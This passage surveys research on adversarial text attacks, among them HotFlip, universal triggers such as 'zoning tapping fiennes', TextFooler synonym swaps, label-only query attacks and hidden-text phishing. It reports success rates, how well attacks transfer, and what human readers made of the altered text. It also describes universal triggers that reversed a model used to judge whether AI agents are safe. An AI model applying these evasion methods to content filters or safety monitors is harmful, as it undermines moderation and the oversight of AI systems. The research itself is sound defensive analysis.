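Other senders learn less than Chen and colleagues assume. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defences as four layers, which check in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and, finally, forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Most researchers attack only a content classifier, so a spammer who copied their methods might keep rewording a message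 that Facebook had blocked because of the account.

Many people don't disguise their words at all. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, collected 620,045 posts about video games from Weibo and Reddit. They used a language model to pick out the toxic terms in the posts about romance games for women, which made up fewer than half of the total. They counted each distinct term once and looked for four kinds of variation.

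| | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Characters replaced by similar ones or symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Character substitution, the closest of these to ROCKET's misspellings, is rare on both sites. Insider slang is much more common, and a program that misspells words can't invent it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures leave out posts that fooled the language model, so real disguises may be more common. They also acknowledge that people use slang to show that they belong to a group, without trying to evade a filter.

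Some people who disguise words are not attackers, and a platform that treated every altered spelling as a sign of abuse would punish some of the people it should protect. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who write "le$bean" because they fear that TikTok will suppress posts containing "lesbian". In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Andy Zhao studied a similar habit in the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese film-recap videos. As the title suggests, the creators were responding to the rules they perceived, which may differ from what the filter does.

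### Expertise of another kind

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. They went through pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector had been uncertain about, until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of company names, or misspelled words such as "password". Nothing suggested that the attackers had used gradients, although Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't rule this out from the finished page. The detector worked on images of the pages, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks on text.

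Simple tricks can come from skilled attackers. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. The winners were two scientists from a security company who relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42, after spending some of that time watching their rivals. Another contestant, who worked alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12.

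This weakens the case for measuring an attack's practicality by its number of queries, as Chen and colleagues do. An attacker has reason to limit queries if the site bans suspicious accounts, but where queries are easy to make, the attacker may prefer to make more of them and save a month's work. It also complicates the claim that real attackers lack expertise. Many people who post abuse do lack it, but a professional fraudster may know a great deal about email and web pages and nothing about gradients.

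### Messages that have to persuade

The main objection to the third position is that some messages must be believable as well as understandable. An insult still works with a symbol in the middle of it, whereas odd spelling gives readers a reason to doubt a fake news story or a fraudulent email. Chen and colleagues concede this, but their ratings don't measure how much less convincing a message becomes when it isn't fluent. The annotators judged whether the harmful meaning survived, and they rated only abuse and fake reviews.

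Recent evidence suggests that spammers have been moving away from crude text. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports on a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The study estimated that in April 2025 AI generated 51% of spam emails and 14% of fraudulent emails aimed at businesses. Its lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. Attackers also tested different versions of a scam against each other, so they were still using trial and error, but with fluent text.

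Personal details, as well as fluency, can make a fraud convincing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a 7,700-person experiment in which a language model searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote them a personal email. Recipients clicked almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones. The personal details therefore seem to have mattered more than the fluency. Such a scheme depends on the reader believing that the sender knows them, and deliberate misspellings would make that harder to believe.

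Persuasive text can still fail to get past a filter. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated phishing emails succeeded 54% of the time, as often as those written by human experts. But in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, identified phishing in a set of 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms.

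Some fraudsters deal with this by showing the filter and the reader different text. They add irrelevant words to an email and hide them from the reader using the code that controls its appearance, a technique known as hidden text salting. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, monitored the technique from March 2024 to July 2025 and found it widely used in malicious emails. It also reports that hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) reported more than a million phishing emails of this kind since April, all posing as offers from shops. Barracuda sells email security, so it benefits if the threat looks large, but Cisco had described the same technique a year earlier.

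Hidden padding adds distracting words, as ROCKET does, but hides them from the reader. Senders who use it care whether an edit shows, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggest about attackers in general. But an attack limited to changing a few characters or words, such as HotFlip, could not make an edit this large.

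## Whether attacks found with full access work without it

Attackers who can't get a closed model's gradients can train their own model for the same task, run HotFlip on it, and try the edits on the closed model. HotFlip's practical value depends largely on how often those edits fool the closed model too. In Jia and Liang's experiments, AddSent's sentences transferred well to other models, but AddAny's strings, which are tuned to one model as HotFlip's edits are, transferred much less well.

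### A network that imitates HotFlip

Gil, Chai and colleagues tried this in *White-to-Black* on Google's Perspective service, whose parameters are private. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained their own toxicity classifier, the source model, on Wikipedia comments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had published 160,000 of these with labels.
2. They ran HotFlip on the source model for 13,815 toxic comments, flipping characters until the probability of "toxic" fell below 15%. Each flip gave them one training example, made up of the text before the flip, the position HotFlip chose and the character it put there.
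3. They trained a second network on these examples to predict HotFlip's next flip from the text alone.

Once trained, the network needs no gradients. It reads a comment, outputs one flip, and then does the same with the altered comment. The best version changed the source model's classification after an average of 5.05 flips, while HotFlip needed 4.6 with a beam width of 5 and 4.5 with a beam width of 10. The network was 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam width of 5 and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam width of 10. Random flips took 56 attempts on average.

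Gil and colleagues altered 136 toxic comments until the source model no longer classified them as toxic, then sent them to Google's Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, after about five flips per comment. The researchers treated scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. By that standard, 42% of the comments were no longer labelled toxic. In one example, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22.

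This is real transfer, because the network got no feedback from Perspective while choosing the flips. But the 42% includes comments that only became uncertain, and a site that sends uncertain comments to a moderator would still catch those.

The alterations hardly affected human readers. Annotators called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a different version of the network than the one used on Perspective. That version needed more flips per comment (8.6 on average), so sentences from the actual attack would probably have been easier to read.

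The target's owner had published suitable training data, an advantage most outsiders lack. Gil and colleagues also didn't compare their attack with a simpler one on Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues had already lowered Perspective's scores sharply by misspelling insults by hand. Random flips do badly because they mostly miss the words that matter, but a person writing an insult knows which word to misspell. The experiment shows that HotFlip's edits can transfer to a closed service, but not that they work better there than a person's own misspellings.

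### One string for every input

An attacker can also find a universal trigger in advance, and then doesn't need full access during the attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adapted HotFlip to search for such strings. Once someone with access to a suitable model has found and published a trigger, anyone can paste it into a text.

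HotFlip tries to raise the loss on a single text. The trigger search instead tries to make one wrong label likely on many texts at once:

*t*\* = argmin 𝔼ₓ[*L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*))]

Here *x* is a text, *t* is the trigger, and (*t*; *x*) is the text with the trigger in front. The wrong label the attacker wants is *ỹ*, *L* is the loss against that label, and 𝔼ₓ is the average over all texts of the relevant kind, such as positive film reviews. A low loss means the model gives *ỹ* a high probability.

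The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and puts it in front of a batch of texts. For each word of the trigger, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding and averages it over the batch. If *h̄* is this average, *e* the embedding of the current word and *e′* that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the average loss is

(*e′* − *e*) · *h̄*

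This is HotFlip's estimate, except that the gradient is averaged over the batch and the search looks for the lowest value instead of the highest. Suppose the batch has two reviews. One word would lower the loss by 0.9 on the first review but raise it by 0.7 on the second, an average fall of 0.1. A second word would lower the loss by 0.3 on both. The search picks the second word, although HotFlip would have picked the first if it had been attacking the first review alone.

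Like most later versions of HotFlip, the search uses the estimate only to shortlist words, here perhaps 20 for each position. It tries each of them on the batch and keeps the few best triggers as it moves from left to right. Then it repeats the process on a new batch.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier of film reviews. They banned words that express sentiment, since putting "terrible" in front of a positive review might really make it negative. Their search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

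On textual entailment, putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first. Another model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

### Uneven transfer

Wallace and colleagues write that their triggers "readily transfer" to other models. This was true on entailment, where the trigger word "nobody" cut a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%, even though they had kept that model out of the search for triggers.

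The likely reason is that all three models were trained on the same dataset, SNLI. The people who wrote its sentences used some words much more with one label than with others, and "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then chose trigger words by counting which words went with which label. Three words chosen this way, "no", "tv" and "naked", each lowered one model's accuracy on true entailments to below 4%. An outsider who downloads the dataset can do the same counting without gradients or even a model.

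"Nobody" is also a doubtful trigger because it may change the right answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in automated fact-checking, where 8 of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "neither". The strongest one reduced the model's F1 score to 0.014 but also reversed the claims. When the search had to keep the meaning close to the original, it found weaker triggers. A trigger that reverses a claim ought to transfer to every good model, because a good model should change its answer when the claim is reversed.

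The results on question answering were much less consistent. Wallace and colleagues put a different trigger in front of SQuAD paragraphs for each type of question. Each trigger contained a fixed answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and an attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly that answer. They made the triggers using a simple version of BiDAF, then tested them on QANet, which has a different design, and on two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently.

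| Question type | BiDAF, used in the search | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo word vectors | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The triggers succeeded about 43% of the time on the model used in the search and 18% on the others, with each question type weighted equally. Individual triggers varied widely. On the ELMo version, the "why" trigger did better than on the original model, while the "who" trigger almost stopped working. An attacker who couldn't test the triggers on the target could not have predicted this.

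Averaging the gradients of two BiDAF models trained from different random starting points raised the average success rate on the other three models from 15% to 21% for "who", "when" and "where" questions. The rate fell in two of the nine cases, however. For "why" questions, the search found the same trigger as before.

Testing on the target model helped more. Wallace and colleagues removed words and punctuation marks from the triggers and checked which shorter version worked best on the ELMo model. The success rate of the "why" trigger rose from 49.7% to 72.9%, and that of a trigger for "where" questions rose from 30.7% to 51.3%, evidently because some of the discarded words had suited only the original model. The "who" trigger still reached only 9.5%.

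An attacker can also reuse a trigger with a different answer. When Wallace and colleagues replaced only the answer in the "who" trigger with "jeff dean", it still succeeded 40.8% of the time on the original BiDAF. This is closer to what a dishonest advertiser would need than a general fall in accuracy, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives.

All these models were trained on the same dataset as the model used in the search. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and leave other datasets to later work. Owners of commercial filters seldom publish their training data, so an outsider's substitute model would usually have less in common with the target than QANet had with BiDAF.

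### Nonsense strings and natural ones

A trigger that transfers can still fail if someone notices and removes it, and "zoning tapping fiennes" doesn't look like part of a film review. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that a very simple check of word frequency would find it. Its words appear an average of 14 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews.

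Their answer was to search only among phrases that a text generator would write. The generator turns a list of random numbers *n* into a short phrase. The attack puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts, computes how the classifier's loss depends on *n*, and moves *n* in the direction that raises the loss:

*n*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*n*ₜ + *η*∇*L*]

Here *η* is the step size. Π pulls *n* back whenever it gets too far from its starting point, because the generator produces poor text from unusual numbers. Song and colleagues ran this from 256 starting points and chose the trigger that best balanced lowering the classifier's accuracy against how well it read, measured with the language model GPT-2.

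The table gives the classifiers' accuracy with eight-word triggers from this method and from that of Wallace and colleagues.

| | No trigger | Natural trigger | Nonsense trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Sentence pairs: entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

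The natural triggers were only slightly weaker, but they are natural mainly by comparison with the nonsense triggers. One reads "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" and another "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". When people judged texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with natural triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with nonsense triggers and 83% of real texts. The trigger for neutral sentence pairs begins "the man drowned in hospital", which adds a new claim, so the original label may no longer be right.

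Song and colleagues also found that transfer was uneven. Triggers made on an LSTM, an older type of network, lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers made on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones. Triggers moved between two classifiers trained on different collections of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points, so a trigger can work even when the two models share no training data, at least when the subject is the same.

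Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried a simpler way to find more sensible triggers. They kept the search of Wallace and colleagues but allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalized phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The triggers cut accuracy to as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

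One of their triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". They hadn't banned words that express sentiment, and a reader might well take a review that opens with this phrase as negative. Even "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38% in their tests. They didn't test whether the triggers also work on other models.

Their comparison with random search is more informative. It tries random words and keeps those that affect the loss most. An outsider can calculate the loss from the probabilities a service returns. Random search reduced accuracy to 11.3% on positive reviews and 20.3% on negative ones, compared with 8.6% and 9.3% for the gradient search. This test favours random search because sentiment words were allowed, which makes good triggers easy to find. But random search also did well on entailment, where the task was to make a model predict contradictions. It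 found the word "sisters", which reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for the gradient search.

### Attacks that read only the label

A rival line of work uses neither gradients nor probabilities. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls white-box attacks "excessively idealistic" and credits Maheshwary and colleagues with the first text attack to use only the model's final label. But Saxena had described one a few months earlier in *TextDecepter* (2020), and the spammer in Lowd and Meek's 2005 work also learned only whether a message got through.

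The number of queries soon became the main concern. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues pointed out that online services usually limit how often a user may query them. They criticized Maheshwary and colleagues for maintaining a population of altered texts, which uses up queries, whereas TextHoaxer maintains only one.

The later attacks start as that of Maheshwary and colleagues does, with random synonyms that change the label but usually leave the text in a poor state. They differ mainly in how they then repair it:

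- Ye and colleagues treat the changes as shifts in the words' embeddings and adjust these to bring the text closer to the original. They call this gradient-based, but the gradient is an estimate of how similarity to the original changes, so it doesn't require the target's parameters.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues put original words back one at a time, always choosing the one that restores the most similarity, until any further step would correct the label. They then look for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed.
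- Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, return to the same positions repeatedly, because a word that the attack had to change at first may become safe to restore after others have changed.

To save queries, Guo and colleagues score each new version of the text before they send it:

*π*(*x′*) = *A*(*x′*) · *Q*(*x′*, *x*)

*A* is higher if earlier changes at the same position often produced a wrong label. *Q* measures how fluent the new version *x′* is and how close it is to the original *x*. The program then decides partly at random whether to use a query on *x′*, and is more likely to do so if *x′* scores well compared with the current version.

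The table gives the results against BERT with the smallest number of queries that Guo and colleagues allowed.

| Texts | Average length in words | Queries allowed per text | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| News items | 43 | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% |

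The random synonyms at the start determine the success rates, so earlier label-only attacks have exactly the same rates. The newer methods improve the resulting text. On the Yelp reviews, for instance, the method of Liu, Xu and colleagues changed 23.7% of the words within the same query limit. More queries allow better repairs, but each additional query helps by less and less. Raising the limit for short film reviews from 50 to 150 queries reduced the share of changed words only from 14.0% to 12.1%.

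The attack succeeded somewhat less often against language models. On short film reviews, with 50 queries per review, it succeeded 89.6% of the time against LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023, and 71.7% of the time against a version of GPT-4o mini. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 63.1% and 50.7%. Against GPT-4o mini, the attack had to change about a fifth of the words, which makes it more likely that some edits changed the meaning of the text enough to make the new label correct.

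Ten volunteers labelled a sample of the texts that Guo and colleagues had altered to fool BERT. Their labels matched the originals for 90.6% of the long film reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. In a similar check by Liu, Xu and colleagues, volunteers labelled about 94% of unaltered reviews correctly, so perhaps a quarter of the attack's successes on short reviews weren't errors by BERT. Even excluding those, the attack fooled BERT on well over half of the short reviews.

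Liu, Xu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. They changed an average of 7.1% of the words in the reviews for Google's service and 6.2% for Alibaba's. They compare the attacks by the quality of the altered text, not by how often they succeeded, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can run on a real service than that the services are easy to fool.

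A paying customer of a cloud service can send 350 queries in minutes, but someone posting insults may lose their account after a few posts. An edit that transfers needs no queries to the target model, which is still the best argument for making edits on a substitute model.

### Evidence from newer systems

The clearest evidence that attacks can fail to transfer to other models comes from Li and colleagues, who used HotFlip against search models. With full access, they planted 50 passages among 2.7 million, and at least one reached the top 20 results for 99.2% of new questions on a model called Contriever, but for only 7.0% on another called DPR. When they tested passages on models other than the one used to make them, most of the success rates were 0.0%. HotFlip was also less effective against more recent search models, even with full access.

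Researchers have since also used gradient search against chat models. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) note in *FlipJev* that a study of 13 open models found that transfer was poor and inconsistent.

Transfer worked better in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make translation tests harder rather than to attack a system. Translation systems now do so well on standard tests that their scores are nearly identical, and harder tests would show which are better. The paper took an open model that predicts how well a sentence will be translated and used its gradients to replace words until the prediction was poor. It then used a language model's gradients to make the result fluent again. One news sentence about the Iraq Study Group became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

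The new sentences were also harder for three translation systems whose gradients hadn't been used. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to replace two words with harder ones lowered it only to 0.86, and paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88. The score of Gemini-3-Flash, a closed model from Google, fell by 0.11, about as much as the scores of the open systems. So gradients from an open model can produce text that is harder for a closed one to translate.

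The scores come from an automatic measure, which may be unreliable on strange sentences. When people rated translations by the weakest of the three systems on a scale from 1 to 5, the average fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, and the margins of error overlap. Ratings for the grammar of the English fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Kalikman and colleagues also had much more freedom than a spammer has. They could change the meaning completely, since a translation test needs difficult sentences and not the original ones.

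The strongest recent result against a closed commercial system didn't use gradients. Liu, Wang and Xiao studied Jev, a language model that answers fixed questions about a text by returning a probability for each option. Software developers use it to sort content and to check whether AI agents behave safely. Standard prompt injections failed in all 10,240 tests. A search guided only by the returned probabilities found universal triggers that reversed Jev's answer on an average of 43% of documents that weren't used in the search. The rate ranged from 10% for news items to 67% for patents.

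Liu, Wang and Xiao excluded words related to the question from the triggers so that the right answer would stay the same. One trigger, made with a question about computer science papers, also reversed 90–100% of the answers on five other sets of documents with different questions. This shows that an outsider can find universal triggers on the target itself if the service returns probabilities. But the trigger transferred between tasks on a single model, so the result doesn't show that a trigger made on another model would fool Jev. Each search for a trigger against a single document took 2,000 queries and about two minutes.

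### What would settle the dispute

None of these experiments compares the approaches under the same conditions. Gil and colleagues did not try hand-made misspellings on the closed service they attacked, and the label-only attacks were compared with one another but not with edits transferred from a substitute model. The papers also use different targets, texts and rules about what an attack may change.

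A fair test would use one closed model, such as a working comment filter, and give every method the same comments and the same limits on editing. HotFlip would run on a substitute model and get no queries to the target. Label-only search would get 1, 10, 50 and then 500 queries per comment. Some people would misspell the words they expected the filter to catch. Other people, who hadn't seen the originals, would judge whether each comment that got past the filter was still abusive, and only the abusive ones would count.

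The substitute model would need to vary too, because much of the transfer reported so far may depend on shared training data. One substitute could be trained on the filter's own data, another on similar comments collected elsewhere, and another on a different kind of text. If HotFlip's edits beat hand-made misspellings even with data collected elsewhere, gradients would be useful in practice to an attacker who gets only one attempt. If they won only with the filter's own data, the critics would be right about nearly all outsiders, since few of them have that data.

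For an attacker who can test messages first, the evidence favours methods that query the target. Fifty queries are enough to fool BERT on most short reviews, and probabilities alone were enough to find universal triggers for Jev. Gradients might still reduce the number of queries needed. Wallace and colleagues improved their "why" trigger by half when they shortened it by querying the target. This suggests that an attacker could start with edits made on a substitute and use a few queries to discard those that don't transfer. Comparing this combination with label-only search, at the same number of queries, would show whether HotFlip helps an attacker who can already query the target.

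## Whether small edits keep the meaning and pass unnoticed

An attack exposes an error only if readers would still give the altered text its original label, and some attackers also need readers not to notice the change. Small edits seem more likely to meet these conditions than added or rewritten sentences because they leave most of the original text in place. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested character flips on crowd workers, the workers mostly gave the altered text its original label. Since HotFlip, many attacks have replaced whole words with supposed synonyms, and these have done much worse with human readers.

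### How a synonym swap works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the typical attack of this kind. It needs score-based access. The program begins by deleting each word of a text in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls:

*I*(*w*) = *F*ᵧ(*x*) − *F*ᵧ(*x* without *w*)

Here *x* is the text, *w* is the deleted word and *F*ᵧ is the model's probability for the correct label *y*. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability.

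TextFooler then works through the words, starting with the one that matters most. For each word, it finds up to 50 replacements in a table of word vectors designed to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart. It discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. If any remaining replacements change the target's label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it makes the swap that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

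This cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% while changing 13.9% of the words. In one film review, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". The review was as negative as before, but an older type of classifier now labelled it positive.

Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs, with two judges for each task. The judges' labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on the pairs. They rated the similarity of the altered texts to the originals at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

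Jin and colleagues also described some failures. The program changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", because "show" and "testify" are synonyms in some contexts. In an entailment task, replacing "kid" with "girl" would change the right answer, since a running kid isn't necessarily a girl.

### Four constraints

Attacks allow different changes, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) groups the rules about allowed changes into four constraints and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

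| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

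The last edit keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" next to "thee" might make a reader suspicious. How suspicious a text looks also depends on where it appears. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework could stand out in an academic paper.

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone sharing pirated PDFs doesn't need to hide the edits if the readers already know about them.

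An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If a program has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### What readers made of the swaps

Synonym attacks are supposed to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues checked whether two such attacks, TextFooler and a 2018 attack called GeneticAttack, did so. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one, next to its original, to ten crowd workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required.

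Jin and colleagues' judges had rated TextFooler much more favorably, probably in part because they were rating similarity. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if their meanings conflict. For example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

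An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, across both attacks, the number of cases of "a" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

Workers also saw a mixture of original and altered short film reviews, one at a time, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They suspected 19% of the originals and 57% of TextFooler's reviews. The other 43% of TextFooler's reviews passed as normal, at least with readers who couldn't compare them with the originals.

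### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then built a version of TextFooler whose edits people would judge to preserve meaning. They asked workers to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and found the computed similarity at which people generally agreed that the meaning was the same. This gave them strict thresholds of at least 0.9 cosine similarity between the swapped words and at least 0.98 between the whole passages. The new version also rejected any swap that added an error according to the grammar checker.

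The table compares the two versions in attacks on BERT. "Meaning" is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Morris and colleagues collected these ratings only for the reviews.

| | Success, original version | Success, stricter version | Meaning, original version | Meaning, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
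| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The altered texts were also harder to spot. Workers guessed correctly 58.8% of the time whether a short review had been altered, compared with 69.2% before.

Some of the missing successes may have been valid, because a limit strict enough to exclude most bad swaps also excludes some good ones. Morris and colleagues show ten randomly chosen short reviews. The original version changed BERT's classification of nine, and the stricter version changed only one. Some of the eight lost successes were bad swaps, such as the change from "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But most readers would probably accept the change from "passable date film" to "presentable date film". A swap that keeps the meaning could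 therefore probably change BERT's classification of more reviews than the stricter version's success rate suggests.

To see which limit mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from the stricter version.

| Limit removed | Success on long film reviews | Success on Yelp reviews | Success on short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Similarity of swapped words | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
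| Similarity of whole passages | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The limit on swapped words accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack on long film reviews succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though the passages still had to be 98% similar. This is probably because one bad swap in a review of more than 200 words hardly changes the vector for the whole text, so a check on the whole passage can miss it.

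### Better search or looser rules

TextFooler appeared to be a stronger attack than GeneticAttack. Jin and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 95.8% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, compared with 70.0% for the older method. But TextFooler also had looser rules. According to Morris and colleagues, it accepted words with a similarity of only 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. (The TextFooler paper itself gives its limit as 0.7.)

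Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both search methods under the same constraints on short film reviews.

| | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| Success under TextFooler's constraints | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Success under the stricter constraints | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Queries per review under TextFooler's constraints | 77 | 3,226 |
| Queries per review under the stricter constraints | 27 | 4,432 |

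GeneticAttack's search was slightly better both times, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with less than four for changing the search method. TextFooler's improvement was in speed, since it needed a small fraction of the queries.

That is relevant to HotFlip too, because HotFlip uses a gradient to search. It produced few word swaps under its own similarity limit, which fits the same pattern, although it measured similarity with different word vectors.

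### Attacks that do equal damage

Another way to compare attacks fairly is to adjust them all to do the same damage, then look at the texts they produce. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, did this with six attacks on sentiment classifiers, including TextFooler and the word-swapping version of HotFlip. They judged each attack by whether its texts fooled the classifier, stayed close to the originals, read naturally and kept the original sentiment. They measured the first three automatically, but argued that only people could judge the last.

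Changing only a few words could still change a review's meaning. HotFlip cut one classifier's accuracy on short Yelp reviews from 96.8% to 75.3%, and its altered reviews scored 80 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals but only 38 for similarity of meaning. TextFooler's reviews scored 88 and 84 after lowering accuracy by a similar amount. In a small survey, crowd workers also judged HotFlip's reviews to be poor paraphrases. HotFlip's text read almost as naturally as the originals when accuracy fell only to 92.5%, but it became less fluent as the attack pushed accuracy lower.

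Xu and colleagues' survey only partly supports their conclusion that all the methods in a way "cheat" by flipping a review's sentiment. For HotFlip and TextFooler, workers agreed with the original sentiment more often under the heavier attack than the lighter one. With 50 reviews per setting, that difference may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that these two attacks relied more on flipping the sentiment as they did more damage.

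The attacks also showed a tradeoff between text quality and transfer to other models. TextFooler's examples were the best overall, but they were the least effective when Xu and colleagues made them for other classifiers and then tested them on BERT. TextFooler stops as soon as the target's label changes, so its texts fall just past that model's decision boundary. TYC, the attack that transferred best, produced poor paraphrases.

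### When the checker makes the mistake

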